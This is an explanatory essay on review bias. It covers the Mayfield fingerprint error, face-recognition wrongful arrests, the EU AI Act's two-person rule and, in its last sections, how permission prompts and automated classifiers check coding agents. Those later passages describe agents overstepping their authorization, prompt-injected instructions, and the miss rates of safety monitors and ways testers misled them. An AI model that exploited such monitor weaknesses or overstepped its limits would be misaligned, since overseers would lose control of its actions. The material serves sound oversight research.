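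Mayfield went home the next day, but the laboratory's examiners still disagreed about the print. Green believed it was Mayfield's, while two colleagues suggested that the lower part was Mayfield's and the upper part Daoud's. Wieners soon thought that the Spanish were right, but he no longer trusted his own objectivity and kept quiet. He asked Stephen Meagher, a unit chief who had not worked on the case, to review the print. Meagher judged it too poor to identify anybody, and the FBI withdrew the match on 24 May. In July, the FBI formally identified the print as Daoud's.

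### What caused the error

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* lists the unusual similarity of the two men's fingerprints as the first cause. Ten features of print 17 matched the fingerprints of both Mayfield and Daoud in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. In published reports of similar prints from different people, no more than eight or nine features had matched.

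Searching a huge database makes such a coincidence much more likely. Daoud was not in the FBI's files, so the computer could only give Green the strangers whose fingerprints were most like Daoud's. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated certified examiners' mistakes, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 false matches, all but one of which had started with a computer search.

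A second major cause was reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print. Green charted 15 features as shared by print 17 and Mayfield's finger, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were smudges and breaks that Green took for features once he had seen something similar in Mayfield's print. He also changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked for the computer, to make them fit Mayfield's print better. He had read four of those five correctly the first time.

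Those 15 features also made the match exempt from a rule requiring a supervisor's written approval for any match with fewer than 12. But the supervisor would probably have been Wieners, who agreed with the match anyway.

Soon after the error, the FBI invited seven outside fingerprint specialists to review it. They concluded that knowing Green's verdict had "tainted" the checks by Massey and Wieners. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence for this. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes. Colleagues said he would not let another examiner's opinion sway him, and he did not depend on Green for work. The Inspector General also gave weight to the fact that Moses, who was under no pressure to agree with the FBI, had made the same mistake.

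Moses was free of office politics, but his review is weaker evidence than that suggests because he knew the FBI's verdict. He later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners said that knowing what Green and Massey had concluded biased his own review, because he thought so highly of them.

But the Spanish examiners knew the FBI's verdict too, and they rejected it. This may have been easier because the other suspects were local Moroccans and an American lawyer seemed out of place. The similarity of the prints could also have fooled a verifier who didn't know Green's conclusion. So we can't tell from this case whether blind verification (fingerprint examiners' term for blind review) would have prevented the arrest.

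The laboratory's wider record is more worrying. A supervisor had to settle any disagreement between a verifier and the first examiner. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001, and his unit had made thousands of identifications, but he had never had a disagreement to settle. Perhaps the first examiners were very careful, or perhaps the verifiers were not catching mistakes. An insurer whose checkers never object to a claim should ask which explanation applies to them.

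### What experiments with examiners have found

The largest test of examiners' accuracy from that period suggests that an independent second examination could be very effective. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. When the prints came from different people, the examiners wrongly declared a match 0.1% of the time, or six times in all. When the prints came from the same person, they wrongly ruled that person out 7.5% of the time. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examination would have caught all six, along with most of the wrong exclusions.

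If four examiners each had a 0.1% chance of a false match and worked independently, all four would make the same false match about once in a trillion comparisons. Green, Massey, Wieners and Moses all wrongly matched the print to Mayfield. Either this pair of prints was hard enough to make each of them far more likely to err than usual, or the later examiners were following the earlier ones, or both.

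Experiments can separate the two explanations by keeping the prints the same and changing what the examiner knows. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested within the next year, without knowing when. A colleague then showed each expert a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in 2000, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield case. The colleague told them to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the original match.

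The experiment had no control group, so some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of the five experts would change their minds in only about one in 2,000 such experiments, so the story about Mayfield almost certainly had an effect.

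The Mayfield story was unusually powerful, however, because the match was famous for being wrong and the experts had good reason to think they already knew the answer. A colleague's signature carries much less information. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton tried more ordinary hints, such as a suspect's confession. Six experts reversed 4 of 24 earlier decisions when they had a misleading hint and 2 of 24 when they had none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

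Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim came closest to reproducing the verifier's situation in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (2009). They gave some fingerprint specialists no earlier conclusion, some a report containing conclusions, and some the supposed conclusions of an internationally known expert. Seeing earlier conclusions made the specialists more cautious. They made fewer errors and gave fewer definite answers than specialists who saw none. Laypeople who did a similar exercise were more likely to adopt a wrong verdict.

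This result counts against the idea that an experienced verifier will simply repeat what a colleague has said. It may not carry over fully to everyday work, because study participants may suspect a trick, while a verifier who has agreed with the same colleague hundreds of times has little reason to suspect an error. Caution can also do harm, since an examiner who declines to decide on a good print may leave a crime unsolved.

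An earlier verdict can also influence the first examiner, if a computer has ranked the candidates. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, slipped 3,680 candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the true match appeared. Its position affected how often the examiners missed it. False matches were more common near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

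Mayfield was fourth on Green's list, so his rank probably doesn't explain much. Green had also searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match, which is one reason the Inspector General rejected the theory that he trusted the computer too much. Still, the 2012 result suggests the easy precaution of shuffling the list and hiding the scores. A designer can do the same for an AI judge.

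### How blind verification works

If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the checker can infer the first verdict from the request. To hide that verdict, the laboratory must also send pairs that the first examiner did not match.

After the Mayfield case, an FBI review team proposed one blind verification in each case report. The verifier would receive the matched pair together with a decoy pair, and up to 10% of these packages would contain no match. The Inspector General supported the idea but pointed out that in a case with several matches, only the first verification would be blind, and the verifier would know which one it was. The Inspector General preferred to put decoys into a small share of all verifications and to have someone other than the first examiner choose them.

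Even then, a verifier who knows that 90% of packages contain a match has a strong hint before opening one. More decoys would weaken the hint, but each takes up an examiner's time. Decoys also have to be difficult, or the verifier will spot the real pair at a glance. One of the Inspector General's consultants warned that convincing near-matches are hard to find. Difficult decoys also test whether the verifier is paying attention, as planted test cases do.

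Blind verification also needs a way to handle disagreement. Under the old FBI procedure, a verifier who refused to confirm a match started a dispute that could end with a supervisor ruling that one of the examiners was wrong. The Inspector General worried that verifiers would let a colleague talk them into agreeing, and suggested having new examiners compare the prints from scratch. This might have helped in April 2004, when the Spanish laboratory disagreed and the FBI left the same two people to reconsider their own work.

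The FBI tried blind re-examination on 16 old matches that, like Mayfield's, had come from computer searches of digital images. Examiners who did not know the original conclusions confirmed all 16. This is only partly reassuring, because even if one in ten such matches were wrong, a sample of 16 would contain no errors about 19% of the time. The Inspector General also thought the FBI had checked the wrong group, because the quality of the digital image had not caused the Mayfield error. The laboratory had made about 1,200 matches through computer searches, and the Inspector General suggested re-examining those in which only one print identified a suspect.

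### Linear sequential unmasking

Blind verification keeps the first examiner's verdict from influencing the second examiner, but it would not have stopped Green from seeing features of Mayfield's finger in a smudge. Linear sequential unmasking addresses that problem by controlling the order in which an examiner receives information. Dror, Thompson and colleagues described it in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), building on an earlier procedure for DNA evidence.

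The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone, and records its features and how certain each one is, before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can still make limited revisions afterward, but has to document every change, and the first reading stays on file. A claims handler could do the same by writing down the address and total on the plumber's bill before opening the AI system's proposal.

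Green, by contrast, told investigators that when he compared two prints, he ignored the features he had marked for the computer and looked at the print afresh. He therefore never had to explain why five of his seven original readings had changed. Linear sequential unmasking would have put those changes in the file for others to question. Ten features really did fit both men, so Green might still have declared a match, but with a weaker case.

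Some revisions should be allowed, because a clear print sometimes draws attention to a real detail that the examiner had overlooked. The Inspector General recommended giving less weight to features that an examiner notices only after seeing the suspect's print.

The main drawback of documenting every print in full before looking at candidates is wasted time, because most computer searches do not lead to a match. The Inspector General suggested a compromise in which the examiner looks quickly through the candidates and, if one seems promising, sets it aside and finishes documenting the crime-scene print. This takes less time, but the examiner has already seen the candidate and may remember it. The Inspector General also warned that the new documentation rules as a whole would require many more staff or fewer cases.

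### Whether examiners need the context

Some examiners object that hiding information can make their work worse, and the Mayfield case partly supports them. Meagher said he could not explain the differences between the prints without knowing more about the plastic bag and how the Spanish police had developed the print. The FBI's counter-terrorism staff had received a description of both by 22 March, but apparently never passed it to the laboratory.

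That kind of information helps an examiner interpret a smudge, but Mayfield's religion does not. The laboratory did not know he was a Muslim when it made the match, but by the time the Spanish objected it knew this and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners admitted that he might have reconsidered more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising. Laboratories can give examiners the facts about how a print was made and withhold the rest, but someone who is not doing the comparison then has to sort the information.

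A colleague's verdict is also relevant, but the laboratory can compare the two verdicts afterwards. Their agreement is stronger evidence if neither examiner knew the other's conclusion.

The FBI has adopted much of this. In *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the Inspector General reported that examiners now had to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before seeing any known print. This rule was stricter than the compromise the Inspector General had proposed. The laboratory had also introduced a blind verification procedure, which it revised that April. Some other forensic laboratories still let examiners move back and forth between the prints. Mattijssen, Kerkhoff and colleagues (2016) described how the firearms section of the Netherlands Forensic Institute had begun to keep irrelevant case information from its examiners.

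## Face recognition matches and the rule that two people must confirm them

Police search databases of faces much as the FBI searched its fingerprint files. Software ranks the people who look most like the suspect, and an examiner decides whether any of them is worth investigating. A common precaution against false matches is to have a second person confirm each match, and a European law will require this for some uses from December 2027.

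Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shoplifting he did not commit, after at least seven people had accepted a face recognition match between him and the shoplifter. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, describes his case in *Williams v. City of Detroit* as the first publicly known wrongful arrest from a false face recognition match.

### From a blurry still to a warrant

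On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He was inside for two minutes, and the security cameras never got a clear view of his face. Five months later, a detective asked for a face recognition search, and the Michigan State Police carried it out.

Their examiner, Jennifer Coulson, later described her search under oath in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). She chose one of three stills, cropped other people out of it and ran it through three algorithms. Two of them, made by Rank One and NEC, searched the state's driving licence photos and mugshots, and each returned 243 faces in order of similarity. The third searched an FBI database and returned nothing. A licence photo of Williams was ninth on Rank One's list, but no photo of him was on NEC's. Coulson knew this, but told a lawyer she had done "nothing" with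 the information.

Coulson compared Williams's features with the still and liked the match, particularly the nose, the lips and the pattern of facial hair. She then emailed a report naming him as an investigative lead to Angela Yankowski, her supervisor's supervisor, for peer review. Yankowski agreed with the report without having received the lists of faces or Coulson's notes on the comparison.

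The report went to Detroit with a warning in capital letters that it was not probable cause for an arrest. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by Williams's lawyers, describes what happened next. Detective Donald Bussa took over the case and tried to show photos to the shop's staff, one of whom had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, so Bussa turned to Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She already knew that face recognition had produced a match. With Bussa standing nearby, she compared six photos with a still she had brought and picked Williams.

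Bussa requested a warrant the same day. He wrote that "Facial recognition came back with a hit" and that Johnston had identified Williams, but left out that she wasn't an eyewitness. None of his supervisors was in the office, so he got a signature from a timekeeping sergeant with no investigative experience. A prosecutor and then a magistrate approved the request, though Bussa had sent neither of them the video.

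Police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When investigators showed him a still of the thief, he held it next to his face, and the investigators realised they had the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest. Detroit later settled the lawsuit without admitting liability, so no court has ruled on the lawyers' account of what Bussa did.

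### What each approval added

| Who accepted the match | What they had to go on | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Coulson | A still and two ranked lists | A trained comparison of the faces |
| Yankowski | Coulson's report | A second opinion on the pair Coulson had chosen |
| Johnston | The video, a still, six photos and news of the match | Another comparison with the same footage |
| Bussa | The report and Johnston's choice | No new facts |
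| The sergeant, prosecutor and magistrate | Bussa's request | No new facts |

Every approval depended on the same two minutes of video. Nobody checked where Williams had been that day, although his lawyers say he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time. Bussa also suspected the thief of stealing from other shops, and the police had a number plate from those thefts, but the plate had no connection to Williams.

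Meanwhile, as in the Mayfield case, people later in the process learned of the approvals but not the reasons to doubt them. Coulson knew that one of the algorithms had not listed Williams, but Yankowski did not. Bussa knew that Johnston had never seen the thief, but the magistrate did not.

The line-up would have been weak evidence even with a real eyewitness. Suppose a witness picks the offender 80% of the time when he is among six photos. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the offender than the other five people do, the witness will pick him at most one time in six, so picking the suspect makes the odds of his guilt about five times higher. But face recognition finds people because they resemble the offender. If the witness would pick such a lookalike 60% of the time, picking him raises the odds of guilt by only a third. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged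 lineup" and blames it for every wrongful arrest involving face recognition in Detroit.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the settlement's other terms, including new rules for the city's police.

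The most useful rule is that police now need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before they can put him in a photo line-up, and a face recognition lead doesn't count. A lead and a successful line-up together are not enough for an arrest. Bussa had nothing else, so under this rule he could not have arrested Williams.

The settlement also requires an examiner who finds a lead to get another examiner and a supervisor to agree, and all three must sign. Two commanding officers must then approve any arrest in writing. The rules for searches do not bar the second examiner from knowing whom the first one chose, so a check like Yankowski's would still be acceptable.

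The line-up rules limit what people know much more strictly. The officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect. The witness must have seen the offender in person, and the police may not tell the witness that they used face recognition. It is odd to protect the witness from an earlier judgment but not the second examiner, whose task is similar.

The report on each lead must now describe any problems with the image, such as poor light or a hidden face. It must also state how many other photos of the same person are in the database and when each was taken. This could have helped Williams, because the photo that matched came from an expired licence, and his lawyers say his current one, also on file, had not come up as a likely match. But the new form doesn't include the candidate's position on the list, so the detective still wouldn't learn that Williams had been ninth.

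Detroit police also agreed to audit every arrest and warrant that had followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The Williams case shows why old leads need review. In April 2019, Detroit began requiring a second examiner for its own searches, and that September it stopped using face recognition for non-violent thefts. It did not apply either rule to existing leads, and it arrested Williams in January 2020. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

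### Later arrests

Another person in Detroit had suffered such an arrest before Williams. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes the arrest of Michael Oliver, 27, on 31 July 2019 for allegedly snatching a phone. He spent more than two days in jail. Bussa had also obtained the warrant for Oliver's arrest, according to Oliver's lawyers in *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021). Bussa asked the prosecutor for a warrant to arrest Williams on the same day that Oliver was arrested.

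In February 2023, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. The police defended the facial recognition software and blamed the way a detective had run the photo line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*.

Police in the United States had made more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by June 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Nobody knows what share of matches this represents, because there is no count of correct arrests or of wrongful ones that never became public.

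One of the longest detentions began in July 2025, when US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman, at gunpoint in Tennessee. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, 2026).

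Rules that call a match "only a lead" have not prevented mistaken arrests. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a rule when one of its detectives allegedly relied on a match alone to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). This early ruling decided only that the case could continue, so the detective may still win. But it gives police a reason to look for other evidence, which requiring another signature would not.

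### How well people review face matches

People often make errors when they review the software's candidates, even if they do it every day. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. The software picks similar faces from a large database, and the reviewer decides whether any of them belongs to the applicant. Participants made errors on more than 50% of the lists for adults and more than 60% for children. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did better than both groups by about 20 percentage points, so training and selection probably matter more than experience.

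A second reviewer may not catch these errors, because a search of millions of faces, like the fingerprint search that found Mayfield, tends to turn up close lookalikes that can fool both reviewers.

The first result can also influence the second reviewer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision about each pair, supposedly by a computer or another person, and others saw no label. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, regardless of the decision's supposed source.

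Howard and colleagues also found that the labels changed how much similarity volunteers needed to see before they called two faces a match. Volunteers who saw labels were still just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, so they had not stopped paying attention. If the same is true of police examiners, telling them to look more carefully will not help much, but hiding the first decision might.

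Telling people to ignore the label does not seem to work either. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a fictitious algorithm gave the right answer on 60% of trials, the wrong one on 20% and no answer on the rest. Participants had been told to ignore the label, but they were still more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The effect may be larger for poor images. Barragan, Howard and colleagues found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, 2022). The Shinola thief's cap and the bad lighting may have had a similar effect, although nobody has tested this.

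All these experiments involved comparing one face with another, and most participants were not professionals. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* also cites experiments in which labels from a real system made people more accurate overall. This is a reason to delay the software's answer rather than withhold it permanently.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

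Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act bars an organisation from acting on an identification made by a remote biometric identification system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These systems work out who somebody is, without their active involvement, by comparing their face or other physical traits with a database. A passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport is exempt.

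The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot decide this for itself, but a government could lift the requirement for cases like Williams's, where a mistake can put somebody in jail.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed it, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports. The new date for this group of high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

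Lawyers could read "separately" in two ways. On the weaker reading, each person must do their own check, so two people cannot look at a screen together once and both sign. On the stronger reading, each must also reach a conclusion without knowing the other's. The purpose of the rule favours the stronger reading, since a second check adds little if the first decides its outcome.

The wording favours the weaker one. Article 14(5) does not require hiding one person's conclusion from the other. Recital 73, which explains the rule, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and suggests that automatic logging of the two checks could be enough. It also warns against unnecessary burdens and delays. An organisation could therefore probably comply without blinding anybody, although it would be free to go further. Coulson and Yankowski might well have satisfied the rule if it had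 applied in Michigan.

Even under the stronger reading, both people would know the software's result, because that result is what they have to confirm. An organisation could hide it only by mixing in pairs that the software had not matched, as some proposals for blind verification of fingerprints do.

The Act also limits what police may do with a confirmed match. When they search recorded images, Article 26(10) forbids them to base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output. Detroit's rule is stricter. Under a rule like the Act's, Bussa could have argued that he relied on Johnston as well as the software, but the settlement would still have required further evidence.

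### Whether two checkers see more than one

A two-person rule relies on the second person catching some of the first one's mistakes. If people ease off when they share the work, as they did in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, most of that benefit can disappear. Two people who each catch 80% of failures and work independently catch 96% together. If each catches a quarter fewer, as in that experiment, their individual rates fall to 60% and they catch 84% together, only four percentage points more than one person working alone.

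In this type of experiment, people do several control-room jobs at once and can easily neglect one. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people three tasks from a simulated chemical plant, including cross-checking a highly reliable automated process. In another version, with 46 people, those who thought a crewmate was monitoring the same process cross-checked it less often and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. A supervisor could have seen the drop in effort by counting the cross-checks.

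The circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues is more worrying because the loss did not show in how much people searched. The robot missed all five of the defects in question, which are exactly the errors a second check is supposed to catch, so the pair found only what the student found. That was 66% of the defects, compared with 84% for students working alone.

But this result comes from only five defects, and the robot's perfect record until then probably encouraged the students to trust it. Cymek notes that earlier studies found no such loss of effort when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that people may even work harder to compensate for an unreliable one. A second examiner is therefore most likely to relax when the first has an excellent record.

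Confirming a face match also differs from searching a circuit board, because the second examiner has only one pair of faces to compare and less opportunity to skip part of the work. The experiment by Howard and colleagues is probably the better guide to this task, and it suggests that the main danger is that the first result will influence the second examiner.

If reduced effort is also a problem, individual feedback may help, since it removed the loss in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. Face examiners may get very little feedback. Coulson testified that nobody from the Detroit police ever contacted her about the lead she sent them.

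## Approving a coding agent's actions again and again

Coulson compared two faces and wrote one report, but a programmer who works with a coding agent may have to approve an action every few seconds. Coding agents are AI systems that edit a software project's files and run commands on the programmer's computer, sometimes for hours. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

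People check coding agents at two points. While an agent works, it can show a permission prompt, where the user approves or rejects a single action, such as deleting a folder. When it finishes, it can open a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the project's shared code. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, another programmer reads the changes and approves them, requests improvements or just comments.

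### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a language model instead of permission prompts to determine what may run, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

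Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation. But even the early group let the command through about five times in six, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command.

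Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both checks would therefore have let through 110 dangerous commands, compared with 116 for auto mode alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

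### How far the result applies

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if the agent had deleted a database. A programmer with a week's work in the folder has more reason to read the approval prompt, and she knows what she asked the agent to do. On the other hand, people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

The figure also depends on how common unsafe requests are. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers denied 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers had no more at stake than the testers, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.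 The share of unsafe requests in real use is much closer to that in Anthropic's experiment.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall result. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest and read least from the start.

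Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was changing the default. In the article, it does not list the commands or report how many harmless ones the testers and auto mode blocked. That number matters because a checker that blocks everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse it for obviously dangerous commands.

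### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. An attentive reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which is not subject to boredom, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

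Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they are willing to say no. Plans may get more attention because they are rarer and written in plain language. People also have more to object to in a plan. A programmer can reject one because she prefers a different design, but she has no such reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. The difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans.

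People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

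*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files.

Some experienced users may have changed how they supervise. In Anthropic's usage data, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A person who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may be a better supervisor than one who approves every step, but can't step in fast enough to stop a command that does its damage in half a second.

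### How automatic review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without a check, but most other actions go to the classifier. Its first stage is quick and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons for longer about whatever the first flagged, and either confirms the block or lifts it. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

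The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removed the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on the company's test of agents that overstep. This setup resembles blind review, except that it hides the proposer's arguments instead of a previous reviewer's verdict.

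On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The same problem can arise with human reviewers, because a second reviewer who reviews only the first one's objections may overturn a correct objection and has no chance to catch a wrong approval.

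An early approval can mislead the classifier too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but decided that the user had consented to it. Sometimes it treated a single approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent to the next one.

Independent researchers have since found that coding agents' permission checkers often approve unauthorized actions when the user's request is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as clearing out old experiment files for a range of tickets, when the user was allowed to delete only his own files but hadn't said so. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what was allowed. The checker in Codex approved 78 of 84, and the one in Qwen Code, a Chinese agent,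 approved 28 of 35. All three also blocked some permitted actions, and there was no clear sign that they could distinguish permitted actions from unauthorized ones.

Auto mode's miss rate therefore depends heavily on the test, although the software also changed between tests:

| Actions tested | Share that auto mode's checker let through |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the checker against some of them | 7% |
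| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Actions outside limits that the user had mostly left unstated | 54% |

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered contained the rule the action broke. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and resubmitted the same actions. The miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code and to between 20% and 26% for the other two, and all three blocked fewer permitted actions. Using a stronger model as the checker had not reliably helped.

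A checker can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given. The user often knows the rule because she knows whose files are involved, but this helps only if she reads the approval prompt. Anthropic's testers couldn't use this advantage in the experiment because they weren't working on their own projects.

### What automatic review leaves to people

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's paid plans, though people who had already chosen another setting kept theirs. A later release extended the change to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI had introduced its own version of auto mode in April, and the code editor Cursor also has one. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the familiar reason that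 people stop reading prompts after they have seen enough of them.

With an automatic reviewer, few decisions still reach the user. In one example from OpenAI's own use, an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 720 would previously have required a person's approval. The reviewer denied seven, and the agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases, which left three for a person to handle. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it does not guarantee security.

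Programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's automatic review in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that it is better than constant prompts, but notes it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He doubts it could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to install an innocent-looking package that steals data. He would rather keep agents away from anything they could damage or leak.

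People still approve plans and decide which actions the agent must never take. Anthropic also recommends that they check risky changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode is no substitute for careful review there. Somebody still has to review the finished code. At companies that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic. Auto mode may not be the whole cause, because keen programmers may have been the first to switch it on. But if it is part of the cause, removing the approval prompts sends more work to the people who review pull requests.

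### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

Yu and colleagues studied those people. They used records from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity) over seven months of 2025. They picked out the 400 reviewers who had each reviewed ten or more pull requests from AI agents, which gave them 11,429 reviews. They then put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest with the latest:

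| | First tenth of a reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without deciding | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The last row shows a fall of 22%. The rise in approval is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, if we compare the first half of each person's reviews with the second half. Just over half of the reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest stayed the same.

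Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. AI-written code was less likely than human-written code to be approved in January, but more likely by June. The AI's pull requests did not get shorter, so having less to read does not explain why reviewers approved more of them.

### Habituation, justified trust or overwork

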